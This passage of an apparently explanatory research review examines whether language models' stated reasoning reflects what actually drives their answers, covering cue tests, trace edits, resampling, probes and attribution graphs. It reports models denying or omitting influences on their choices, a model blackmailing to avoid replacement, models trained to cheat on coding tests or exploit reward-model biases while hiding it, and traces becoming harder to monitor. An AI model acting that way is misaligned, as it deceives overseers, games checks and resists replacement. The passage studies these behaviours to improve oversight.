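Ambiguous questions can also produce contradictions. Earlier versions of the dataset gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell as the researchers filtered out ambiguous pairs. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. This remaining ambiguity can't account for GPT-4o-mini's result, but it makes a rate such as the 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking hard to interpret.

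The method identifies inconsistent pairs but not which of the 20 rationales in a pair is at fault. It also depends on questions with a right answer, which moral and economic choices usually lack.

### Pushing a choice in both directions

When a choice has no right answer, a researcher can cue the model towards each option in turn and compare the results. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people they would prefer to save, such as five young people or six old people. They presented each choice in three versions: without a cue, with a cue towards one group, and with the same cue towards the other. One of the seven cues was "I personally would prefer to save [group A]." The researchers adapted two existing benchmarks in the same way: BBQ, which tests for social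 stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday moral conflicts.

The cues shifted choice rates by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the rescue task, 17.7 in BBQ and 12.3 in DailyDilemmas. Repeating the prompts without a cue moved the rates by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, so little of the shift was due to chance. Cues often had a larger effect in one direction than in the other. This difference was significant in 44.4% of the rescue conditions in which a model had seemed neutral.

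In the rescue task, letting the models reason weakened the effect of social cues, such as a user's preference, but more than tripled the effect of worked examples that favoured one group. The reasoning traces suggest that models took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule.

Sometimes a cue had the opposite of its intended effect, which Blandfort and colleagues call a backfire. They measure a cue's effect by the change in the log-odds of choosing the group it favours:

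s = ln(odds with the cue) − ln(odds without the cue)

A negative s means the cue backfired, making the model less likely to choose the option the cue favored. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 chose to save the old over the young in 42.8% of trials. When the user expressed a preference for saving the old, it chose them in 30.1%, which gives s ≈ −0.55. The effect persisted across ten rewordings of the cue.

Backfires made up 17.7% of the significant effects in the rescue task and 10.5% in BBQ, but only 0.2% in DailyDilemmas. They were concentrated in certain models. On the first two tasks, about three-quarters of the significant effects for GPT-5.2 without reasoning were backfires, compared with almost none for DeepSeek V3.2. Averaging over both models could make a cue look weak when it has strong effects in opposite directions on the two. The ordinary cue test would miss the backfires because it keeps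 only the answers that moved towards the cue.

### What the models reported about the cue

In a follow-up, Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their decision and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of 5,200 significant backfire trials, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. This result mostly reflects GPT-5.2, which accounted for 5,100 of the trials. DeepSeek acknowledged an effect in 92% of the other 100. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies, and its classifications were not formally validated against human labels.

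Blandfort and colleagues tested for a backfire in each condition as a whole, then counted every sampled trial from a condition that showed one as a backfire trial. Many of the choices in those trials would have been the same without the cue, so the result doesn't show that 78% of these reports were false. In one trial, GPT-5.2 noted a remark that people tend to prefer saving the elderly, and said it had chosen the other group because that saved three people instead of two. It may well have made the same choice without the remark.

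The averages do set a limit on how many denials can be true. If a cue shifts the choice rate by Δ, it must have changed at least that share of the decisions. If a share d of all the reports deny any effect, then the share of reports that are false denials is at least

d + Δ − 1

or zero if this is negative. In the example of the user who preferred the old, Δ is 0.127. GPT-5.2's denial rate across its backfire trials in the rescue task was 0.834. The sum falls short of 1, so at these rates every denial could be true.

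When a cue backfires more strongly, fewer of the model's denials that it had any effect can be true. In a small pilot with an emergency-room scenario, GPT-5.2 favoured patients who arrived by private ambulance in 53% of trials. When the prompt added that the chief of emergency medicine preferred those patients, the rate dropped to 12%. If the model had denied any effect as often as in the rescue task, at least 24% of its reports would have been false denials, though it would be impossible to tell which ones.

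The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek's admissions. Acknowledging an effect in 92% of trials overstates the cue's influence if the cue changed only a small share of the choices. Such self-reports are better checked in aggregate, by comparing how often a model reports an effect with how much its choices shifted.

### Comparing every concept in the prompt

A cue test covers one factor, chosen by the researcher. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to all the main concepts in a prompt. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials, citing skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70% of trials. No explanation in either version mentioned gender.

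Their method gives each concept two scores. A second model first lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The causal effect (CE) measures how far the answers move:

CE = average over the rewritten versions of D(answers to the rewritten question ‖ answers to the original)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts. It is high when the explanations cite the concepts that most affect the answer and leave out those that have little effect.

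One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must choose which man is "generally incompetent" or answer that this is undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
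| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which affected its answers most. Its score is −0.34. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72, although its explanations also almost never mentioned wealth, which had three-quarters as much effect on its answers as the concept they did mention. Because a model can have a fairly high correlation even when its explanations omit an important influence, researchers should report the scores for each concept as well as the overall score.

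Both models nearly always chose "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, though the situation was no less ambiguous. The researchers infer that the mention of wealth had triggered the models' safety training, an influence the explanations did not report.

The same approach suits the prisoner's dilemma. A researcher could vary the number of rounds, the payoffs and the word "partner" one at a time, then compare each factor's effect on cooperation with how often the rationales cite that factor. This needs many runs. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to every version of a question, but with only 30 questions per dataset, GPT-4o's overall score on the social-bias questions could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86.

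Changing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that influence the decision. If a patient has two symptoms and either would be enough for the diagnosis, removing only one changes nothing. Both symptoms then get a low causal effect, and a rationale that cites them looks unfaithful. Zhou and colleagues' definition has the same problem, since it treats a suggestion that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway as non-influential. Changing concepts in combination would help, but it would take many more runs.

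### Whether silence proves unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to cue tests that treat a reasoning trace as unfaithful because it omits a hint that influenced the answer. No readable account can cover everything in a model's computation, they argue, so such a trace may be incomplete without being wrong about what it does mention. They ran the standard cue test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer as unfaithful. Other tests, which alter the reasoning itself, classed many of the same traces as faithful, including more than half for some models.

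Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether the models would mention the hint if sampled repeatedly. For each question, they sampled up to 128 traces and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability approached 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16. They take the rise as a sign that much of the failure to mention the hint is due to incompleteness.

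This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A researcher who collects one rationale per decision will still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, more samples should make a mention more likely for every hint. The curves for hints in metadata or black squares stayed almost flat, but a mention rate close to zero would also produce an almost flat curve.

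Their mediation analysis is more persuasive. It separates the influence that a hint has directly on the answer from the influence that passes through the trace. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint, and let c and cₕ be the traces the model writes for each. The researchers mix these inputs and read off p, the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

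indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the model reads the original question and the trace it wrote for that question. Adding the hint but keeping that trace raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Keeping the original question but inserting the trace written under the hint raises it from 10% to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. In this last case the model doesn't read the hint, so the hint can affect the answer only through the trace.

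For traces that did not mention the professor, the indirect effect was positive in all three models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which gives away the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. In a follow-up with a larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

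This counts against the idea that a silent trace has no effect on an answer the model has already settled on. In the chemistry example, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write a chemical argument for C, which then makes C more likely. The result supports the influence claim, that writing the text affected the choice, but not the causal claim. The trace presents the chemistry as the reason for C, but the model would not have made that argument without the professor's opinion.

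Whether to call such a trace unfaithful or merely incomplete depends partly on what the reader needs from it. It gives someone checking the chemistry an argument to check, but someone counting how often the model defers to authority would record this case as a chemical judgement and get the wrong total. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) accordingly reports three separate measures for hint data, which are acknowledgement, the match between concepts and explanations, and help in predicting other answers.

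Zaman and Srivastava still regard the cue test as a useful measure of "verbalized sensitivity to a known intervention". With a correction for chance, it estimates how often a model's rationales disclose a factor that changed its answer. It can't verify the other reasons in a rationale, and a model that discloses planted hints may not disclose other factors. A low score does rule out one common inference. If rationales rarely acknowledge a user's opinion even when it changes the answer, then finding few rationales that cite the opinion is not evidence that it had little effect.

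## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

In a cue test, a researcher changes the prompt and then checks the rationale. To test whether writing a reasoning trace affected the answer, the researcher keeps the prompt fixed, changes the trace and checks whether the answer changes.

### Editing the trace

Most of the edits used in these tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). In an invented example, a model playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma writes: "The game has ten rounds. If I defect now, the other player will retaliate. Nine more rounds of cooperation would earn me 27 points. So I should cooperate."

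The simplest edit is to cut the trace after each sentence in turn and make the model answer at once. If the model cooperates in half the runs after the first sentence and in nearly all of them after the second, the answer seems to depend on the second sentence, which is about retaliation. If it nearly always cooperates after the first sentence, it didn't need the rest of the trace to reach that answer, though it may still have used it. A jump after the last sentence is weak evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning, because "So I should cooperate" states the answer and the model only has to copy it. Forcing an early answer can also produce a guess that the model would never have made if it had finished the trace.

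To insert an error, the researcher changes the second sentence to "If I defect now, the other player cannot retaliate" and lets the model continue from there. A switch to defection suggests that the model used the sentence. If the model still cooperates, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have corrected the error without mentioning it, as the model did in the earlier example when it wrote 16 for the side of a triangle and then calculated with 13.

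Paraphrasing the trace changes its wording but keeps its meaning. An unchanged answer is reassuring here because it suggests that the trace affects the answer through its meaning to an English reader, not through some pattern in the phrasing. But the answer will also stay the same if the model doesn't use the trace, so the test is informative only when another test has already shown that the answer depends on the trace. If the answer changes, the paraphrase may simply have lost a detail.

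The filler test replaces the whole trace with meaningless text of similar length, such as a row of dots. A model runs once for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation whatever the words are. If a trace improves the answers and dots do not, the content of the trace probably matters. But the model may never have learned to use dots, in which case the test can't show how much an ordinary trace helps through the extra computation alone.

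Lanham and colleagues found that models' dependence on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks. Cutting the reasoning short often changed answers to algebra problems but rarely changed answers to easy science questions. Replacing the reasoning with filler text did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so neither extra computation nor hidden patterns in the wording seemed to explain why the reasoning helped. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

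### Resampling from a chosen sentence

An edited trace contains text that the model did not write and perhaps never would have written. A changed answer may then be a reaction to the oddity of the text. Resampling avoids this. The researcher cuts the trace just before a sentence, lets the model write on from there many times, and keeps the continuations that begin with a different thought. These are compared with continuations in which the original sentence stays:

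effect of the sentence = P(answer | sentence kept) − P(answer | model wrote something else)

If the model cooperates in 90 of 100 continuations that keep the sentence about retaliation, and in 60 of 100 that begin with a different sentence, the sentence's effect is 30 percentage points. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this method on mathematical problems in *Thought Anchors*. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, tended to affect the final answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

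A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), applied resampling to stated motives. In one set of scenarios, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it is about to be replaced and finds compromising information it could use for blackmail. Some traces that lead to blackmail include sentences about self-preservation, but resampling those sentences had little effect on how often the model blackmailed. A researcher who had labelled the traces and counted motives would have reported self-preservation as a driver of the behaviour, based on sentences that barely influenced it.

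Resampling tests only the effect of the written sentence, so this result doesn't rule out the motive itself. The threat of replacement is in the prompt, and the model can respond to it whether or not the trace mentions it. To find out whether the threat matters, the researcher has to remove it from the prompt.

Editing a sentence by hand can also miss an effect, because a model that loses a reason in one sentence may state it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the content stopped coming back. Important planning statements were hard to remove, and removing them had large effects. In decision-making tasks, hand edits had smaller and less stable effects than resampling. A null result from inserting or deleting a sentence by hand is therefore weak evidence that the reason in it didn't matter.

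Sentences that detectably affect the answer may be uncommon in reasoning about moral judgements. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sampled continuations from longer and longer openings of each trace. They looked for any stretch of reasoning that, with at least 95% confidence, shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On SCRUPLES, a set of ethical judgements with two possible answers, only 15% of traces from GPT-OSS-20B contained such a stretch (95% interval 8% to 22%). On difficult science questions, the figure for the larger GPT-OSS-120B was 42%. This comparison is limited because the models differ, and the method would miss many small influences that add up. Even so, anyone who counts moral reasons in traces should first test whether the traces affect the answers.

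### Making the model unlearn a step

Deleting a sentence from a trace doesn't remove the information from the model. If the trace for a medical question includes "aspirin thins the blood", the model can still use that fact after the deletion without writing it down. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (EMNLP 2025), Tutek and colleagues trained a model until it no longer held the information in one step of its trace, then checked whether its answer to the question changed. They also checked that the training left its other answers and general abilities intact, since broader damage to the model could also change the answer.

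Making the model unlearn a key step often changed its answer, and when the altered model wrote a new trace, the trace tended to support the new answer. The steps that mattered most by this test were not reliably the ones people found convincing, which again shows the gap between faithfulness and plausibility.

If the answer changes after unlearning, it depended on knowledge that the step expresses. But writing the step may have made no difference, because the model might have used the same knowledge without writing it down. Unlearning can therefore support a rationale whose text had no influence on the answer. The method also suits facts better than motives. It is fairly clear what removing the fact about aspirin means, but removing a model's whole concept of fairness would change the model in many other ways.

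### Detecting unfaithful traces one at a time

These tests usually give a rate for a whole set of traces, but someone relying on a particular rationale needs to know whether that one is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains traces from four models on logic, general knowledge, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they could not settle. They found 389 unfaithful traces among 1,183. Of these, 185 led to a correct answer, so checking the answer would not have exposed them.

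The researchers then ran eleven detection methods on the traces. Two are baselines: random guessing, and perplexity, which here measures how fluent the text is. Five change something and flag the trace if the answer stays the same when it should have moved, or the reverse. Two use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and two ask a language model to judge the trace, either step by step or as a whole. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that the experts also called unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful traces that the method flagged):

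F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table averages the published scores over the four subjects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 25 |
| Perplexity | 37 | not run |
| Adding mistakes | 52 | 38 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 38 | 30 |
| Removing steps | 37 | 35 |
| Early answering (truncation) | 45 | 37 |
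| Paraphrasing | 39 | 40 |
| Answer tracing (token probabilities) | 47 | not run |
| Information gain (token probabilities) | 38 | not run |
| Judge, step by step | 64 | 45 |
| Judge, whole trace | 72 | 52 |

A method that flagged every trace would score about 49 on the pooled data, because a third of the traces are unfaithful. By that standard, most of the interventions are useless for single traces. Adding mistakes was the best of the interventions, especially on algebra, where it scored 67 for Llama and 59 for Qwen. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Each line of algebra usually depends on the one before, so an error anywhere should carry through to the answer. But an answer about biology may rest on one remembered fact, in which case editing any other sentence has no effect.

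The judges' lead is harder to interpret. Nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning well enough to label over 1,000 traces, so the experts looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps (24% of the signs they recorded) or an explanation that discusses only the evidence for one option. A judge looks for much the same signs in the same text, while a truncation test uses evidence the experts never had. If a trace reads well but has no effect on the answer, the experts will probably call it faithful, and the benchmark will count a truncation test's flag as an error even though it may be correct. The benchmark therefore measures how well each method matches the experts' judgments. It doesn't show whether judges detect unfaithfulness better than interventions do, so a high score for a judge is no reason to skip the interventions.

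The judges also did much worse on the two stronger models. On Gemini's biology traces, all five interventions outscored both judges. Shen and colleagues suspect that more capable models write misleading traces that are more convincing. The models in the study are now old, so current models' traces may be even harder to judge by reading.

### Why dependence varies with difficulty

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so some of the computation appears in the text. The model doesn't have to write down its steps for problems within that limit. This would explain why Lanham and colleagues found that answers to easy questions depended little on the written reasoning, and that larger models' answers depended on it less.

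METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested the idea by making clues harder to decode. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gave models math problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer. Others hid it in a calculation or riddle that the models could solve almost every time with a reasoning trace and almost never without one.

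METR counted a trace as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. By this definition, only three of 21,272 traces were plausibly unfaithful when the clue needed written work. Under a stricter definition, which required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models often failed even on hard clues. In an example METR invented, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace meets the first definition but not the second, because it shows all the arithmetic but gives a false account of where it came from.

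That may be good enough for detecting the use of a clue. OpenAI's o3 read the problems and traces without seeing the clues, and correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one and 96.2% of the runs that had not. But the dream trace is a failure if the goal is to count stated reasons, because a classifier would file it under the wrong source. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more than usual.

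Other results seem to show the opposite. In Shen and colleagues' logic problems, the experts judged 38% of traces unfaithful on hard problems and 18% on easy ones. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that harder tasks consistently gave less monitorable traces, meaning traces that tell an observer less about what the model is doing. The most likely explanation is that "hard" covers two different conditions. METR kept only clues that the models could reliably solve by writing, so its hard cases were hard only without a trace. A model may fail an ordinary hard problem even with a trace, and it will then skip steps, contradict itself or guess. Difficulty makes a model do useful computation in the text only when writing is enough to solve the problem.

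Most decisions that researchers collect rationales for are not difficult in METR's sense, because a model can choose between cooperating and defecting, or between saving one group and another, without writing anything. The choice-only arm described earlier gives a first indication of whether the model needs a trace. If it chooses the same way with and without one, it didn't need the writing, but only truncation or resampling can show whether it used the writing anyway.

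What counts as difficult also changes with each generation of models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models became better at reasoning without a trace as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some changes in architecture improved this ability further. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with text prediction. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives a clear example of the effect of architecture. The company built a research model that can run its middle layers several times for each token. Without a trace, the model could handle tasks of about 16 seconds with one pass through these layers and 37 seconds with three. Its traces grew shorter but stayed legible.

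OpenAI also found that later training can make models better at controlling what they write in their traces, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through those traces. It calls this ability and the ability to reason silently imperfect proxies, and a model that can reason silently will not necessarily do so. But a result showing that one model depends on its trace shouldn't be applied to its successor without a new test.

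### Training traces to be more informative

Anwar and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection between trace and output by further training. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The training rewards a trace if its own output is more likely after it than after the other traces:

reward = log P(output | prompt, its own trace) − log(average of P(output | prompt, trace) over all the traces)

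The reward is then divided by the length of the output. Suppose half of a model's traces favour cooperation, and the model cooperates with probability 0.9 after those traces and 0.1 after the others. The average probability is 0.5, so a trace that favours cooperation gets a reward of log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.59 before the division. The reward would be zero if the probability were 0.5 after every trace. It would also be zero if the model always cooperated, however candid its traces were.

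The method concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, because the model could otherwise raise its reward by developing a private code. Training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one.

In one experiment, the researchers started from a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and keep the cheating out of its traces. A monitor reading those traces caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces instead brought detection to just 3.9%, so length can't explain the improvement. The model also doesn't seem to have succeeded by copying its answer into the trace, since removing such copies made little difference.

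The evidence on whether the answer depends on the trace is weaker. In the programming experiment, and in one where a customer-support model concealed product defects, cutting the trace short changed the outcome more after training than before. On three safety benchmarks, training did not increase this effect, although the plans in the traces matched the answers better. The share of traces containing a stretch of reasoning that shifted the answer rose from 15% to 18% on ethical judgements and from 42% to at most 46% on science questions. In both cases the intervals before and after training overlap heavily, so the increases may be noise.

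The training also changed the models' behavior. Cheating in the programming experiment fell from 86% to 27%, mostly because the model now wrote traces that led to honest code. Less cheating is welcome in a product, but the change is a problem for a researcher who wants to explain the original model's decisions, because the informative traces come from a model that decides differently.

Even a perfectly informative trace can leave out a cause of the answer. The reward measures how much the trace reveals about the output, not what made the model write the trace. In the earlier example, truncation, error insertion and resampling could all show that the answer depends on the chemical argument, and the training would reward that argument even though it never mentions the professor's opinion that prompted it. Anwar and colleagues also tested the models on the ethical judgements with a cue towards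 one answer, and the models chose that answer about as often after training as before.

Resampling can show how a hint influences a trace that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues found that such a hint can make certain sentences slightly more likely at each point in the trace, and that the effect persists in the partly written trace after the hint is removed from the prompt. No single sentence carries the hint, so neither a reader nor a classifier would find it in the text, and only a comparison with runs that never had the hint would reveal its influence.

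## Comparing rationales with what is known of the internal process

Cue tests can show that a rationale leaves out an influence, and edits to a reasoning trace can show whether the text affects the answer. To check whether a rationale describes the process correctly, a researcher also needs evidence about that process from a source other than the model's own account. The researcher can trace which internal components contribute to the model's answer, or train a probe, a small program that reads a variable from the model's internal state, such as the answer it is about to give. A researcher can also train the model to follow a known decision rule, or plant a concept inside it, and then compare its reports with the rule or concept.

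### Tracing the features behind an answer

For each token a model processes, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features are patterns of activation that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers trained a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, and calculated how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, calls the resulting map an attribution graph.

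The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in that model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

In the addition example, the model had to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and the graph showed two parallel paths. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to produce a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens".

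This is the method taught in schools. The model did combine a 6 and a 9 to get the final 5, but according to the graph, the tens digit came from the rough estimate, not from carrying. The researchers traced the answer in the same conversation in which they asked for the explanation, so the mismatch doesn't come from comparing two prompts. They attribute it to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learning to add through whatever internal changes make its answers more accurate.

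Other evidence confirms that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. It was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

The case of reasoning backwards is closer to the rationales that researchers usually collect. The model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user mentioned having got 4 by hand for the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by the 5 in the next step. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. In a contrasting problem, the graph showed the model working out the square root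 of 0.64 from the square root of 64.

A classifier would probably label both traces as calculation. Changing the user's suggested answer, as in a cue test, also distinguished the two cases, because the first trace always ended at the suggested answer and the second always gave the correct root. Only the graph shows where the hint entered, at a step that reads like independent arithmetic. It can't show why the model used the hint, because the method doesn't trace how a model comes to attend to one part of the prompt over another.

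Lindsey and colleagues also traced a motive in a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The training had also penalised the model for mentioning those biases, so asking it for its reasons would not have revealed them. One supposed bias favoured poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features for such biases cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Another bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model suggested chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Ordinary recipe features contributed most to this answer, apparently because training had turned the behaviour into a habit, but suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to vegetables. A complete rationale for suggesting chocolate would therefore have to mention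 both the habit and the aim of scoring well with the reward model.

These cases show that a model's stated method can differ from the one it used, but not how often this happens. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published selected successes. Even in those, the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. In the hint example, the researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, which someone auditing an unfamiliar moral or economic decision would usually lack.

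### Reading an answer before the trace states it

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the value of some variable from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations recorded from many examples where they know that value, then test it on new examples. A probe takes less work than a full trace of the features, so researchers can apply it to thousands of answers.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B would eventually choose. At each point in a trace, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when forced to stop reasoning there, and with the answer a second language model reported after reading the trace so far. The second model reported "N/A" if the trace did not yet indicate an answer.

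On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to the eventual answer before the trace began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

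The researchers also compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. If the text reveals the answer as the model arrives at it, the two rise together and the difference between their rates is close to zero. The difference was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model's traces lagged behind its probe even on hard questions.

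Hesitation in a trace was partial evidence of uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe started with at least 90% confidence and never fell below it. These traces contained about 2 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. But some still occurred in the high-confidence traces, so a researcher who labels "wait, let me reconsider" as doubt will sometimes be wrong. The moments also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

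A model's stated reason can be true even if the model chose its answer before writing the rationale. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model might settle on cooperation as soon as it reads that there are ten rounds, then write a paragraph weighing both options before it cites the remaining rounds. That rationale would misrepresent when the model decided but correctly identify why. A probe for the answer can reveal the error about timing, but not whether the stated reason is true.

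### Why a readable variable may not be a used one

Training another probe for the reason itself would not show that the model used that reason, because a probe learns whatever predicts the variable, whether or not the model uses the same information. The prompt states the number of rounds, for example, so a probe could probably read that number from the activations of a model that ignores it when choosing. To test for use, the researcher has to change the activations, for instance by replacing those that encode ten rounds with those that encode one, and see whether cooperation falls. For early answers, stopping the model serves a similar purpose, because it shows that the model can already act on the information.

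*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives an apparent example of information that a model holds but doesn't use. Gemma 2 9B was given a string of brackets and had to name the one that must close next. It never got the answer right, although a probe recovered the number of open brackets from its activations with 82.0% accuracy. The example isn't clear-cut, because the number of open brackets doesn't determine which type comes next, and the probe may have picked up the number from the written steps, each of which included it.

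Their logic problems are a clearer example. Probes could identify whether the correct answer was true or false with roughly 92% accuracy in each of three models. The researchers then corrupted a step in the written reasoning, removed everything after it, and measured the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival in the model's internal scores. The lead shrank by 84% in DeepSeek-Coder and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B but grew by 52% in Gemma, a difference that the probe results did not reveal.

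Ye and colleagues also report that written steps lose their influence after 70% to 85% of the reasoning. That claim seems too general, because on the logic problems the influence peaked at the last of 16 steps in two of the three models. The study tested small models on 100 problems per task.

A probe can miss a variable that is present in the model. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary probes, which look at one token at a time, did little better than chance at predicting the answer, while a probe that combined information across tokens succeeded. Their probes also worked on GPQA-Diamond after training only on MMLU, but both tests offer four options and have known correct answers. A researcher studying moral choices would have to train and test a new probe, which requires access to the model's activations.

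### Training in a rule that the researcher knows

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 agents, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each agent had a random weight from −100 to +100 for each attribute. The agent picked the option with the higher score:

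score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each w is a weight, and each x is the value of an attribute on a common scale. If the weights for ceiling height and floor area were both negative, Macbeth would prefer smaller condos with lower ceilings, whatever most buyers want.

The training data contained 50 choices by each agent but not the agents' attribute weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights each model had learned. The estimates correlated with the agents' weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute, so that the models couldn't infer the answer from their earlier choices. The table shows how well the models' reports correlated with the estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

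| Model's training and the preferences it reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| No training, reports compared with the trained models' weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on choices, trained-in preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
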